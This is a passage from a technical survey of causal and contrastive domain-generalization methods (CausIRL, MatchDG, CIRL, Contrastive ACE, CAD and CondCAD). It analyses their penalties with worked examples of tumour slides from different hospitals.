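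A predictive representation can also satisfy the wrong conditions, although the argument assumes that none does. If only the stain differs between hospitals, the tissue satisfies all three conditions. Shape in Colored MNIST also satisfies all three, so a representation of shape alone gives no reason to prefer one graph, although SaCRL selected the anti-causal graph there in 92% of runs. When the right feature satisfies all three conditions, choosing the wrong graph does not by itself penalize that feature, but the choice still determines which spurious features the penalty rejects.

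SaCRL identified the correct graph in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 synthetic samples from the canonical graphs, and in 75% to 95% of runs on data that Behnam and Wang simulated from published causal networks. Results were less clear on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. SaCRL chose the anti-causal graph when the test domain was paintings or sketches, and the graph that implies invariant prediction when it was photographs or cartoons. A statistical test rejected all three conditions in every case, so Behnam and Wang describe the selected graph as the closest one and do not claim that it is true. They also chose the penalty weight by accuracy on the test domain, which is oracle selection.

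Javidian (2026), in *Causal Domain Adaptation*, makes a different trade-off for data with known individual variables. The method predicts from the target's Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant to the target, and it can use a blanket learned from data instead of a known graph. It again relies on the invariant-prediction condition, assuming that the relation between blanket and target is the same in the new domain. Javidian warns that transfer can fail if this relation changes.

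## CausIRL: from a causal graph to a CORAL or MMD penalty

CORAL, MMD and DANN align the marginal distribution of Z without using a causal graph. In *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022) derive the same condition from a causal graph and propose a different way to compute the penalty. Their method, CausIRL, works with either CORAL or MMD.

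### The assumed graph

The graph describes an anti-causal task. The label Y and the domain D affect unobserved generating factors $G_1,\dots,G_k$, which together determine the input, $X:=g(G_1,\dots,G_k)$. No factor causes another, although common causes may make them correlated. Y and D are independent, so every domain has the same class proportions. The encoder's output, $Z=\phi(X)$, is the last variable in the chain.

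Suppose the tumour slides vary in three factors. The disease affects the shape of the cell nuclei, the hospital (D) affects the background tint, and both affect how dark the nuclei look. Chevalley and colleagues call every factor that D affects a style variable, so tint and darkness are style variables and shape is not.

A representation that keeps only shape meets all three independence conditions in this graph, because every path from shape to the hospital contains a collider. The graph therefore gives no reason to prefer marginal alignment to class-conditional alignment. Class-conditional alignment would exclude more spurious features. With equal class proportions, it implies marginal alignment, but marginal alignment does not imply it. For example, colour in Colored MNIST meets the marginal condition but not the class-conditional one.

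Darkness is difficult to handle because it contains information about the disease but also varies with the hospital. If an encoder can estimate from the tint how strongly a hospital stains its slides, it can subtract the stain's effect from darkness and keep the rest. If nothing in the image besides darkness indicates the stain's strength, the encoder can become invariant only by losing some information about the disease. Chevalley and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between invariance and accuracy, and they designed their penalty to account for it.

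### Invariance as the absence of a causal effect

Chevalley and colleagues call Z invariant to D if D has no total causal effect on Z. The term "total causal effect" comes from a textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017) and refers to a hypothetical experiment. For example, if tissue samples were assigned to hospitals at random and the distribution of Z still differed between hospitals, the hospital would have a total causal effect on Z.

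In the assumed graph, ordinary data give the same answer as this experiment. The joint distribution factors as

$$p(d,y,g,z)=p(d)\,p(y)\,p(g\mid y,d)\,p(z\mid g).$$

Conditioning on $D=d$ means dividing by $p(d)$. Intervening to set $D=d$ means deleting the factor that describes how D arises. Because D has no causes in the graph, that factor is also $p(d)$, and both operations leave $p(y)\,p(g\mid y,d)\,p(z\mid g)$. Summing over $y$ and $g$ gives

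$$p(z\mid do(D=d))=p(z\mid D=d).$$

Thus D has no total causal effect on Z exactly when Z has the same distribution in every domain, which is marginal alignment.

This definition is weaker than the word "invariant" suggests. Colour in Colored MNIST passes the marginal test, so a representation consisting of colour alone counts as invariant. Chevalley and colleagues describe independence from D as only a necessary condition for independence from the style variables.

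One can also state the condition with soft interventions, which draw D from a new distribution $N$ over the domains instead of setting it to one value. Z then has the mixture distribution $\sum_d N(d)\,p(z\mid d)$. If Z has the same distribution in every domain, all such mixtures are equal. The converse also holds. Suppose two mixtures of hospitals A and B give A different weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The mixtures differ by $(\alpha-\beta)(P_A-P_B)$, where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the distributions of Z in the two hospitals, so they are equal only if $P_A=P_B$.

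### Two random mixtures instead of all pairs

CausIRL compares mixtures. Its objective is the prediction loss plus

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{N,N'}\big[\text{dist}(P_N(Z),P_{N'}(Z))\big],$$

where $N$ and $N'$ are random distributions over the training domains, $P_N(Z)$ is the resulting mixture, and dist can be CORAL, MMD or another distance. Each training step approximates the expectation with a single pair of mixtures:

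1. Draw a batch of $n$ examples from each training domain and encode them.
2. For each domain separately, choose a split point at random between 0 and $n$.
3. Put the examples before the split point into a first pool and those after it into a second.
4. Compute one distance between the pools, multiply it by $\lambda$, and add it to the prediction loss.

The usual penalty averages the distances between all pairs of domains. K domains have $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so five domains require 10 distances and a hundred require 4,950, whereas CausIRL always computes one. This reduces computation for CORAL, because the computation for the two covariance matrices grows only in proportion to the number of examples. For MMD, computation falls by less than the number of distances does, because one distance between large pools requires a kernel value for every pair of examples. With five domains and 32 examples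 from each, the pairwise code published by Chevalley and colleagues computes 30,720 kernel values per step, and their mixture code computes between 19,200 and 25,600. Both numbers grow with the square of the number of domains.

### How soft the constraint is

Suppose there are two hospitals with 32 patches each. If the split points are 24 for A and 8 for B, the first pool contains 24 patches from A and 8 from B, and the second contains 8 from A and 24 from B. The means of the pools, apart from sampling noise, are

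$$0.75\,\mu_A+0.25\,\mu_B\quad\text{and}\quad 0.25\,\mu_A+0.75\,\mu_B,$$

so they differ by half the gap between the hospitals. A squared MMD with a linear kernel is then a quarter of its value for the hospitals themselves. The same fraction holds for any other kernel, because MMD is always a distance between means, after the kernel has mapped the data to new features. Other splits give other fractions:

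| Split points (A, B) | First pool | Second pool | Gap in means, relative to A and B | Squared MMD, relative to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 0 | 32 A | 32 B | 1 | 1 |
| 32, 16 | 32 A, 16 B | 16 B | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| 24, 8 | 24 A, 8 B | 8 A, 24 B | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 16, 16 | 16 A, 16 B | 16 A, 16 B | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, only sampling noise keeps the penalty above zero, however much the hospitals differ. Chevalley and colleagues call their regularization softer because it averages over such mixtures instead of comparing whole domains. They argue on intuitive grounds that this may give a better trade-off between invariance and accuracy. With unlimited data, the average penalty is zero exactly when the pairwise penalty is, so the regularization is softer only for representations that are not yet invariant.

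For squared MMD, the average can be worked out. Let $c_d$ be the difference between the weights of domain $d$ in the two pools. These differences sum to zero, and for pools $M_1$ and $M_2$ it follows that

$$\text{MMD}^2(M_1,M_2)=-\sum_{i<j}c_i\,c_j\,\text{MMD}^2(P_i,P_j).$$

Split points follow the same distribution in every domain, so the average of $-c_ic_j$ over many steps is the same positive number for every pair. The expected penalty is therefore a constant times the usual pairwise penalty. If the split points are spread evenly, the expected penalty is about 0.2 times the average over pairs for two domains and a little over 0.1 times that average for five. Apart from noise, CausIRL with MMD therefore penalizes the same differences as pairwise MMD with $\lambda$ divided by five or more.

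Chevalley and colleagues drew $\lambda$ for CausIRL from the range 0.1 to 10. If the pairwise method uses the same range, CausIRL applies a much weaker penalty on average, and some of its advantage over the pairwise method could come from that. The random splits might also help because they make the penalty large in some steps and almost absent in others, but separating this effect from that of a weaker penalty would require a pairwise baseline with a rescaled $\lambda$.

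CORAL is slightly different, because the covariance of a mixture also depends on the distance between the means of its parts. With the split points 32 and 16, the covariances of the pools differ by

$$\tfrac23\,(C_A-C_B)+\tfrac29\,(\mu_A-\mu_B)(\mu_A-\mu_B)^\top.$$

A version of CORAL that compares only covariances therefore detects a shift in the means here, although it would miss this shift if it compared the two hospitals directly. Versions that also match means gain little from this.

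Chevalley and colleagues also tested CausIRL with MMD on census data, predicting whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year from a representation that should not reveal the person's sex. CausIRL had the highest income accuracy of the five methods compared (85.0%). But a second classifier predicted sex correctly from its representation 69.8% of the time, compared with 65.5% to 67.7% for the other methods and 67.0% for always guessing the more common sex. CausIRL thus kept slightly more information about both income and sex, which either a softer constraint or a smaller $\lambda$ could explain.

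### What the causal argument contributes

Computationally, CausIRL is marginal alignment with a random choice of what to compare. The loss takes only the encoded examples, their labels and their domains as input. The causal graph is not an input, so a team that drew a different graph and ran the same code would get the same model. The random pools are reweighted samples of the observed data, not data from actual interventions on hospitals, and they match the result of a soft intervention only if the graph is right.

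The graph justifies the penalty by specifying when equal distributions of Z imply that the domain D has no effect on Z. This implication depends on D having no causes and being independent of Y. If Y and D are correlated in the training data, the consequences depend on the reason for the correlation.

Suppose that 80% of patches from hospital A and 20% from hospital B show tumours, because doctors refer more cancer patients to A. Let Z be the perfect detector, $Z=Y$. If tissue samples were assigned to hospitals at random, both hospitals would see the same share of tumours, so D has no total causal effect on Z, and the detector is invariant by the definition of Chevalley and colleagues. But in the observed data, the mean of Z is 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. If one pool has 24 patches from A and 8 from B, and the other has 8 from A and 24 from B, their means are 0.65 and 0.35. The squared linear-kernel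 MMD is then 0.09, so the loss penalizes a representation that satisfies the definition.

In this situation, intervening and conditioning differ, and the correct formula for the intervention is

$$p(z\mid do(D=d))=\sum_y p(y)\,p(z\mid y,d),$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of each class over all hospitals. One could estimate it by giving each class the same weight in every hospital before computing the penalty. CausIRL does not do this, although the reweighted domain classifier in the full CDANN method is a step of this kind.

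If instead something about hospital A, such as pollution in its region, causes the disease, then D has a total causal effect on Y. The perfect detector is still penalized and now also fails to meet the definition, so the definition itself is unsuitable for the task. The observed class proportions could be identical in both cases, so we cannot use them to tell which explanation is right. In either case, the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues implies that strong marginal alignment forces errors.

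Chevalley and colleagues also suggest that fairness datasets probably follow their graph. But they note that the sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, often helps to predict the target. When it does, Y and D are dependent, which the graph rules out.

### Comparing the same object across domains

Other methods use causal reasoning to change what the penalty compares. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, add a variable O to the graph for the object in the image, here the piece of tissue. The object determines the causal features C, which determine the label, while the object and the domain together determine the non-causal features. Objects may be distributed differently across domains even within a class. C then satisfies neither the marginal nor the class-conditional condition, but it does satisfy $C\perp D\mid O$. The matching penalty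 is accordingly

$$\Omega=\sum_{(x,x')}\text{dist}\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big),$$

summed over pairs of inputs from different domains that show the same object. A laboratory could obtain such pairs by scanning each slide on the scanners of two hospitals.

An example in Mahajan and colleagues shows what the pairs add. The input has two coordinates, $x_1=c+a_d$ and $x_2=a_d$, and the label is 1 when the causal feature $c$ is at least zero. The offset $a_d$ is 1 and 2 in the training domains and 0 in the test domain. The values of $c$ are spread evenly over these ranges:

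| | Offset | $c$ when $Y=1$ | $c$ when $Y=0$ | $x_1$ when $Y=1$ | $x_1$ when $Y=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training domain 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test domain | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

The representation $Z=x_1$ has the same distribution within each class in both training domains, and a threshold of 1.5 classifies every training example correctly. With the same threshold, only a quarter of the positives in the test domain are detected, and accuracy falls to 62.5%. The difference $x_1-x_2$ equals $c$ and predicts the class correctly in every domain, but class-conditional alignment rules it out. Same-object pairs favor $x_1-x_2$, because for the same $c$, $x_1$ differs by 1 between the training domains while $x_1-x_2$ does not change.

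Most datasets contain no such pairs. The MatchDG algorithm approximates them, assuming that inputs of the same class have more similar causal features than inputs of different classes. It starts with random same-class pairs from different domains and trains the encoder with a contrastive loss, which pulls paired inputs together and pushes inputs of other classes away. It periodically re-pairs each input with the nearest same-class input from another domain. A second phase trains the final classifier with the matching penalty on the learned pairs.

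Mahajan and colleagues used rotated digits to separate the effect of the pairs from that of the penalty. With training images at 30 and 45 degrees and test images at 0 and 90, ERM reached 59.7% accuracy. The penalty reached 63.8% with random same-class pairs, 69.7% with learned pairs, and 80.4% with true pairs. Most of the gain came from knowing which images showed the same handwritten digit at different angles, and learned pairs recovered about a third of the difference between random and true ones. A real hospital dataset may contain no true pairs.

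In *Causality Inspired Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*, Lv, Liang and colleagues (2022) create the partner artificially. Their method, CIRL, uses the Fourier transform to split an image into amplitudes and phases. The amplitudes mostly reflect low-level properties such as colour and texture, while the phases mostly reflect the arrangement of shapes. CIRL blends the image's amplitudes with those of a random training image and keeps the original phases. Lv and colleagues treat this as an intervention on the non-causal factors.

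The penalty compares the representations of the original and altered images. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, over a batch, between coordinate $i$ for the originals and coordinate $j$ for the altered versions. The factorization loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert C-I\rVert_F^2,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The diagonal terms require each coordinate to remain the same when the amplitudes change, and the off-diagonal terms require different coordinates to be uncorrelated. Suppose that one coordinate encodes shape and has a correlation of 0.9 with its altered version, that another encodes stain and has a correlation of 0.2, and that the cross-correlations are zero. The loss is then $\frac12(0.1^2+0.8^2)=0.325$, almost all of it due to the stain.

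Like CORAL, CIRL uses a correlation penalty, but it compares two versions of the same patch rather than different patches from different hospitals. A difference in tissue between hospitals therefore does not affect the diagonal terms. The causal claim depends on the alteration leaving causal factors unchanged. If the darkness of the nuclei is a sign of disease, changing the amplitudes changes a causal factor, and the loss discourages the encoder from using that factor.

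The off-diagonal terms rest on a different assumption, that the causal factors are independent of one another. They can be independent if they cause the label, as in CIRL's graph. In CausIRL's graph, the disease causes several factors, so they are usually correlated, and the factorization loss would penalize an encoder for keeping them in separate coordinates.

CIRL also has an adversarial part, which does not involve domains. A second network selects the coordinates that contribute least to the prediction, and the encoder learns to make those coordinates predictive too. In an ablation on PACS, the intervention alone reached 85.0% accuracy, the factorization terms raised this to 85.4%, and the adversarial part raised it to 86.3%. FACT, an earlier method with the same amplitude mixing, reached 85.7%. The parts specific to CIRL therefore added only 1.3 points to the intervention alone.

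### Comparing effects on the prediction

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive ACE*, apply interventions to the network instead of the data. For each coordinate $z_k$ of the representation, they compute its average causal effect (ACE) on the classifier's output:

$$\text{ACE}_k(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[w(Z)\mid do(z_k=a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a'}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[w(Z)\mid do(z_k=a')\big]\Big].$$

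The first term fixes the coordinate $z_k$ at $a$ and averages the output over values of the other coordinates, which the method draws uniformly from fixed intervals. The second term, the baseline, also averages over $z_k$. Each image then has a vector of effects, one for each coordinate and class.

For a linear classifier with output $\sum_k w_kz_k$, if the interval for $z_k$ is centred on $m_k$, the effect of $z_k$ is $w_k(z_k-m_k)$. Comparing effect vectors then means comparing representations with each coordinate weighted by how much the classifier relies on it. A difference in stain between two patches does not affect the comparison if the classifier ignores stain. The actual classifier has several layers, so the weights vary with the input.

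These are causal effects on the model's prediction, so they do not show whether the feature is causally related to the disease. If the classifier relies on stain, stain has a large effect on the prediction, and there must be some other reason for the method to discourage its use.

That reason comes from a contrastive loss. For each image, training draws one image of the same class and one of a different class, and the loss is

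$$\max\{\text{dist}(c,c_{\text{same}})-\text{dist}(c,c_{\text{other}})+\delta,\;0\},$$

where the $c$ terms are effect vectors and $\delta$ is a small margin. The loss is zero once the image of the other class is farther away by at least $\delta$. It requires no domain labels. Same-class images often come from different domains, so a classifier that relies on stain gives them different effect vectors and incurs a cost. But if dark stain accompanies tumour in every training hospital, stain separates the classes well and the contrastive loss favours it.

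The later journal version, *Contrastive-ACE* by Wang, Liu and colleagues, adds a domain classifier that predicts the domain from the effect vector, while the encoder and label classifier are trained to make that prediction fail. This is DANN applied to effects instead of features, and it aligns the marginal distribution of effects across domains. Like DANN, it can therefore penalize a correct model when class proportions differ between domains.

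Wang and colleagues tested how much the causal effects matter by running the contrastive loss on ordinary features instead of effect vectors. On five benchmarks, effect vectors without domain labels gave 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points higher accuracy than ordinary features. Adding the domain classifier raised accuracy by another 0.05 to 0.9 points. These averages come from two runs per dataset with oracle selection, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

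## CAD and CondCAD: contrastive penalties on domain information

CausIRL derives its penalty from a causal graph, whereas *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) starts from the classifier and derives which representations Z guarantee that a classifier trained in one domain also works in another. The resulting condition is on the support of Z, the set of values that Z takes with non-zero probability. CAD, the contrastive adversarial domain penalty, and its class-conditional version, CondCAD, are practical approximations to this condition.

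### The worst classifier that fits the source

Suppose a laboratory publishes an encoder, and a hospital trains a classifier on encoded versions of its own slides. Many classifiers may fit these slides equally well, because a classifier can output anything for values of Z that never occur in the hospital. Ruan and colleagues judge the encoder by the worst of them. Let $W_s$ be the set of classifiers with the lowest risk in the source domain $s$. The idealized domain generalization risk (IDG risk) of an encoder is

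$$R_{\text{IDG}}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{s,t}\Big[\sup_{w\in W_s}R_t(\phi,w)\Big],$$

averaged over random pairs of a source $s$ and a target $t$, where every pair of domains can occur. The setting is idealized because the classifier minimizes the true risk in the source, as if the hospital had unlimited data. Any avoidable error that remains is due to the representation or to the shift.

One of the theory's two main assumptions about the domains is generalized covariate shift, which means that the best prediction $f^*(x)$ for input $x$ over all domains is also the best prediction in each domain where $x$ occurs. With logarithmic loss, the best prediction is the probability of each label, so this is ordinary covariate shift. The assumption is weaker when the loss is the error rate. For example, if a patch has a 90% chance of being tumour in one hospital and 60% in another, the best prediction is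 "tumour" in both.

The other assumption is that the set of best predictions is the same in every domain. Under the error rate, each label must be the best prediction for at least one input in every domain. Under logarithmic loss, every label probability that occurs in one domain must occur in all domains, but its frequency can vary. A hospital with only healthy tissue samples violates both versions.

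### An optimal representation needs equal support

Under these assumptions, Ruan and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that an encoder has the lowest possible IDG risk if and only if it meets two conditions:

- A single classifier on Z does as well over all domains as the best predictor on the raw input.
- Z has the same support in every domain.

With such an encoder, a classifier trained in one domain does as well in the target domain as a model trained there on raw inputs with unlimited data.

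One such encoder outputs the best prediction itself, $Z=f^*(X)$. A classifier only has to copy Z, and Z takes the same values in every domain because each domain contains the same best predictions.

If an encoder meets the conditions, two inputs with different best predictions cannot share a value of Z, because no single output would be best for both. Each value of Z therefore has one best output, which is the same in every domain. A classifier with the lowest risk in the source must give this output for every value of Z that occurs there. No other values occur in the target, so the classifier also has the lowest risk there, which makes the conditions sufficient.

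If the supports differ, some values of Z can occur in the target but not in the source. The source risk does not depend on the classifier's output at these values, so the worst classifier in $W_s$ is wrong there. Suppose that, because of hospital B's stain, 30% of its patches have values of Z that do not occur in hospital A. Even if the task is perfectly solvable, a classifier with no errors in A can be wrong on all of these patches.

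Equal support is not enough. A constant representation has equal support but contains no information about the label. The encoder described earlier, whose outputs for tumour and normal tissue swap under a new stain, also has equal support. The prediction condition excludes that encoder because a single classifier must do well in all domains.

### No guarantee without knowledge of the target

The prediction condition covers the target, so source data alone is not enough to check whether an encoder meets it. Ruan and colleagues prove a stronger negative result (Proposition 1). They compare an encoder chosen from source data alone with a constant representation, on which the best classifier always predicts the source's most common label. If the encoder beats the constant on some target whose inputs lie outside the source's support, it does worse than the constant on infinitely many other targets.

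The proof constructs such a target. Because the encoder beats the constant somewhere, the classifier must give some unseen input $x$ a label other than the most common one. Suppose the most common label is "normal" and the classifier labels $x$ "tumour". The target can then be a hospital where 90% of patches are copies of $x$, all truly normal, and the other 10% follow the source distribution. Covariate shift allows this because $x$ never occurred in the source, so the source does not constrain its true label. In this hospital the classifier's error rate is at least 90%, and the constant's is at most 10%.

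Ruan and colleagues suggest that this may explain why domain generalization methods had not reliably outperformed ERM. The result supports this explanation only loosely, because it applies equally to ERM's representation and does not compare any method with ERM. It also does not show that targets like the one in the proof are common. It does establish that a guarantee requires some knowledge of the target or some further assumption about it. A causal graph can provide such an assumption.

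### Captions as a source of that knowledge

Labels from every possible target would provide the necessary knowledge, but nobody has them, so Ruan and colleagues propose using unlabelled data and augmentations instead. An augmentation A is a randomly drawn counterpart to an input, such as a cropped copy of an image or a caption describing the image. It must have two properties.

The method of pairing inputs must preserve the prediction, which means that inputs with the same distribution of partners have the same best prediction. It must also be domain-agnostic, which means that if we group inputs by their distribution of partners, every group contains inputs from every domain.

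Cropping and recolouring preserve the label but are not domain-agnostic, because a cropped sketch is still a sketch. Captions are closer to domain-agnostic. For example, a poster by Ruan and colleagues uses the caption "A dog with floppy ears", which could describe a photograph or a drawing. However, a caption that includes the word "sketch" does contain domain information.

With a suitable augmentation, an encoder is optimal if Z retains as much information as possible about A while having the same support in every domain (Proposition 2). Such a Z determines which group an input belongs to, and all inputs in a group have the same best prediction. The encoder can therefore learn without labels, but it needs inputs that cover the target domain, and captions for them. Ruan and colleagues use this theory to explain the robustness of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions.

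They also tested different augmentations on VLCS. They trained the encoder on all four sources of photographs, then trained a classifier on one source and tested it on the others. Mean accuracy on the other sources was 84.7% when each image was paired with an image of the same class from any source, and 77.5% when the paired image came from the same source. With standard image alterations it was 57.5%, although accuracy within the classifier's training source was still 84.6%.

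The comparison between 84.7% and 77.5% is more informative, because both augmentations use labels to choose the partner and the standard alterations do not. The same change made little difference on PACS, where accuracy was 96.7% with partners from any domain and 96.2% with partners from the same domain.

### From mutual information to a batch loss

Equal support is hard to enforce directly, so Ruan and colleagues penalize the mutual information between Z and the domain:

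$$I[Z;D]=H[D]-H[D\mid Z].$$

The entropy $H[D]$ measures uncertainty about the domain before one sees Z, and $H[D\mid Z]$ measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference is zero exactly when Z is independent of D. The encoder cannot change $H[D]$, so it can reduce the difference only by increasing $H[D\mid Z]$. This term is the average of $-\log P(D\mid Z)$, but $P(D\mid Z)$ is unknown.

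DANN estimates the probability of the domain D given the representation Z with a separate domain classifier. The average loss of any such classifier is at least $H[D\mid Z]$, so DANN reduces only a lower bound on the mutual information between Z and D. If the classifier is weak, the bound can be near zero while Z still reveals the domain. Adversarial training can also be unstable.

CAD estimates the probability from the other examples in the training batch. Take one example as the anchor, with representation $z$ and domain $d$. Each other example $x'$ receives the weight

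$$q(x'\mid z)=\frac{\exp(\phi(x')\cdot z)}{\sum_{x''}\exp(\phi(x'')\cdot z)},$$

where the sum runs over the batch without the anchor. Examples similar to the anchor receive more weight, and all the weights sum to 1. Let $p$ be the total weight of the examples from the anchor's own domain. It serves as the estimate of $P(D=d\mid Z=z)$, much as if the anchor's neighbours voted on which domain it came from. The penalty is

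$$\Omega_{\text{CAD}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log(1-p)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sum_{x'\text{ from other domains}}q(x'\mid z)\Big].$$

CAD adds $\lambda$ times this penalty to the prediction loss. When there are no labels, a contrastive loss replaces the prediction loss and trains the encoder to pick out each input's partner, such as its caption, from all the partners in the batch. In both cases, the domain estimate has no parameters of its own, so all parts of the model minimize the same loss.

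This derivation uses the batch in place of all possible inputs, and counts of domain labels in place of the true domain probabilities. Ruan and colleagues call both approximations "crude". The estimate also assumes that similarity in Z reflects how likely an input is given $z$. If this assumption fails, the estimated information is only a lower bound, as in DANN.

When domain labels are missing, as for most web images, Ruan and colleagues penalize the entropy of Z instead. For a deterministic encoder this entropy is at least $I[Z;D]$, so a low value guarantees that Z contains little information about the domain. The entropy penalty also removes differences within a domain that the prediction does not need, and its results depended more on $\lambda$ than CAD's did. According to Vuong and colleagues, penalties on total information like this one can favour a simple shortcut.

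### What the loss rewards

The table shows the loss for an anchor patch from hospital A, given two other patches from A and two from B, at different similarities $\phi(x')\cdot z$.

| Similarity to patches from A | Similarity to patches from B | Own-domain share $p$ | Loss $-\log(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

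In the top row, the exponentials of the similarities sum to $e^2+e\approx10.11$ for A and $e+1\approx3.72$ for B. B's share is $3.72/13.83\approx0.27$, so the loss is $-\log 0.27\approx1.31$. If all four similarities are equal, they give no information about the anchor's hospital, and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$. The loss falls further, to 0.31, if the anchor is more similar to patches from B than to those from its own hospital, A. The optimum for a single anchor is therefore a share of zero for A, not equal shares for the two hospitals.

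The derivation from mutual information gives the penalty $\log p$, but Ruan and colleagues found training with it numerically unstable, because its gradient with respect to $p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. They used $-\log(1-p)$ instead, which they describe as having the same optima. Both are lowest at $p=0$, but the substitution changes which anchors have the most influence. If $u$ is the log-odds of $p$, the slope of $\log p$ with respect to $u$ is $1-p$, and the slope of $-\log(1-p)$ is $p$. The version used in practice therefore acts most strongly on anchors whose neighbours come mainly from their own domain, which are the ones that most need to change.

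Going beyond balance brings no reward on average over many anchors, provided that $p$ is accurate. Suppose 60% of the patches at some value of Z come from A and 40% from B. Anchors from A have a loss of $-\log0.4\approx0.92$, and anchors from B have a loss of $-\log0.6\approx0.51$. Weighted by these shares, the average loss is about 0.75, which is higher than the 0.69 for an even split.

In a small batch, however, $p$ can be far from the true probability. In a batch with one tumour patch and one normal patch from each of two hospitals, each patch's only same-class neighbour is from the other hospital. If similarity is 2 within a class and 0 between classes, the loss is 0.11 for every anchor, compared with 0.41 if all similarities are equal. The CAD loss is therefore lower when the representation separates the classes, although the distribution of Z is the same in both hospitals in either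 case. With 16 patches per class and hospital, the difference in loss shrinks to about 0.01.

The encoder can also lower the loss without discarding information. If it multiplies every representation by 0.1, all similarities shrink by a factor of 100, and the loss in the top row of the table falls from 1.31 to 0.70. The label classifier can undo the scaling by multiplying its weights by 10, and a separate domain classifier could recover the domain as well as before. Scaling every representation to length 1 before comparing them prevents this particular shortcut.

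In their experiments with CLIP, Ruan and colleagues divided the similarities by a temperature of 0.05. If two similarities differ by 0.1, the larger one then gets $e^2\approx7.4$ times the weight, so the vote depends mainly on the nearest neighbours.

### Comparing only within a class

CondCAD starts from the information that Z provides about the domain once the label is known:

$$I[Z;D\mid Y]=H[D\mid Y]-H[D\mid Z,Y].$$

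The derivation is the same as before, except that the weights cover only examples with the anchor's label:

$$\Omega_{\text{CondCAD}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{\sum_{x'\text{ same class, other domain}}\exp(\phi(x')\cdot z)}{\sum_{x'\text{ same class}}\exp(\phi(x')\cdot z)}\right].$$

The published algorithm selects same-class examples by comparing labels within the batch. Unlike MatchDG, it does not search for examples that might show similar objects. CondCAD is the class-conditional version of CAD, just as the CDANN method of Li and colleagues is the class-conditional version of DANN, but CondCAD needs no domain classifiers.

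The effect of the restriction is visible when class proportions differ between hospitals. Suppose 80% of patches in hospital A and 20% in hospital B are tumour, and each anchor is compared with ten patches from each hospital, eight of them tumour in A and two in B. A perfect tumour detector gives two patches a similarity of 2 if they are of the same class and 0 otherwise.

| Representation | Average CAD loss | Average CondCAD loss |
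|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| Perfect tumour detector | 1.11 | 1.33 |

CAD penalizes the detector for revealing the class, because the class helps predict the hospital. CondCAD gives the detector and the constant representation the same loss, so it does not penalize the encoder for learning the class. CondCAD's higher value, 1.33, is harmless because it reflects how unevenly each class is spread over the hospitals, which the encoder cannot change.

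The restriction also leaves fewer examples to compare. If a dataset has 65 equally common classes spread evenly over three training domains, an anchor in a random batch of 128 has on average about two other examples of its class. In about 27% of cases, none of them comes from another domain. The numerator is then zero and the loss is undefined, so the code has to leave that anchor out of the penalty for that step.

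Ruan and colleagues used the conditional version in their experiments whenever labels were available, so most of the results they report as CAD are for CondCAD.

Their theory justifies a slightly different penalty, $I[Z;D\mid M]$, where M identifies the group of inputs with the same distribution of partners. Ruan and colleagues replace M with the label Y because M is usually unknown. M and Y are equivalent if the partner is a random example of the same class and the input determines the label. If labels are noisy, inputs with the same label probabilities belong to the same group even if their labels differ. CondCAD then penalizes encoding the tissue grade from the earlier example, because the mix of grades within each class differs between hospitals, whereas a penalty conditioned on M would not penalize this. Vuong and colleagues approximate conditioning on M by aligning only inputs with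 the same predicted probabilities.

### Equal support is much weaker than equal distributions

Theorem 1 requires only that the same values of Z occur in every domain, however often. The mutual information between Z and the domain is zero only if each value occurs equally often in every domain. The perfect tumour detector outputs both 0 and 1 in both hospitals, so it is optimal under the theorem. But if the hospitals' tumour shares are 80% and 20%, its mutual information with the hospital is 0.19 nats, while that of a constant representation is zero.

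Ruan and colleagues avoid this conflict in their derivation by minimizing $I[Z;D]$ only among representations that retain all the information about A. Such a representation determines M, so its mutual information with the domain splits into two parts:

$$I[Z;D]=I[M;D]+I[Z;D\mid M].$$

The encoder cannot change $I[M;D]$, which is the 0.19 in this example. The minimum occurs when $I[Z;D\mid M]$ is zero, and equal support then follows because every group occurs in every domain.

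The loss used in practice does not impose this restriction. It adds $\lambda$ times the penalty to the prediction loss, so discarding information about the label can lower the total loss if it reduces the penalty enough. If the penalty were the exact mutual information, the total loss would be $0.19\lambda$ for the perfect detector and $\log2\approx0.69$ for the constant representation. For any $\lambda$ above about 3.6, the constant representation would have the lower loss, although the theorem classes the detector as optimal.

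The weights Ruan and colleagues used on standard image benchmarks were well below this. For CLIP models, $\lambda$ was 0.01 on most datasets and at most 1. For a network trained end to end, it was 0.00001, so small that the penalty can have had little effect on training. The conflict was therefore probably mild in these experiments, but the penalty probably also pushed only weakly towards equal distributions.

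Even the restricted derivation requires more than equal support. Suppose both hospitals use pale and dark stains, but in different proportions. A representation that encodes both tissue and stain has the same support in both hospitals, so it meets the theorem's support condition, but CAD and CondCAD still encourage the encoder to drop the stain. With unlimited data, dropping it would bring no benefit.

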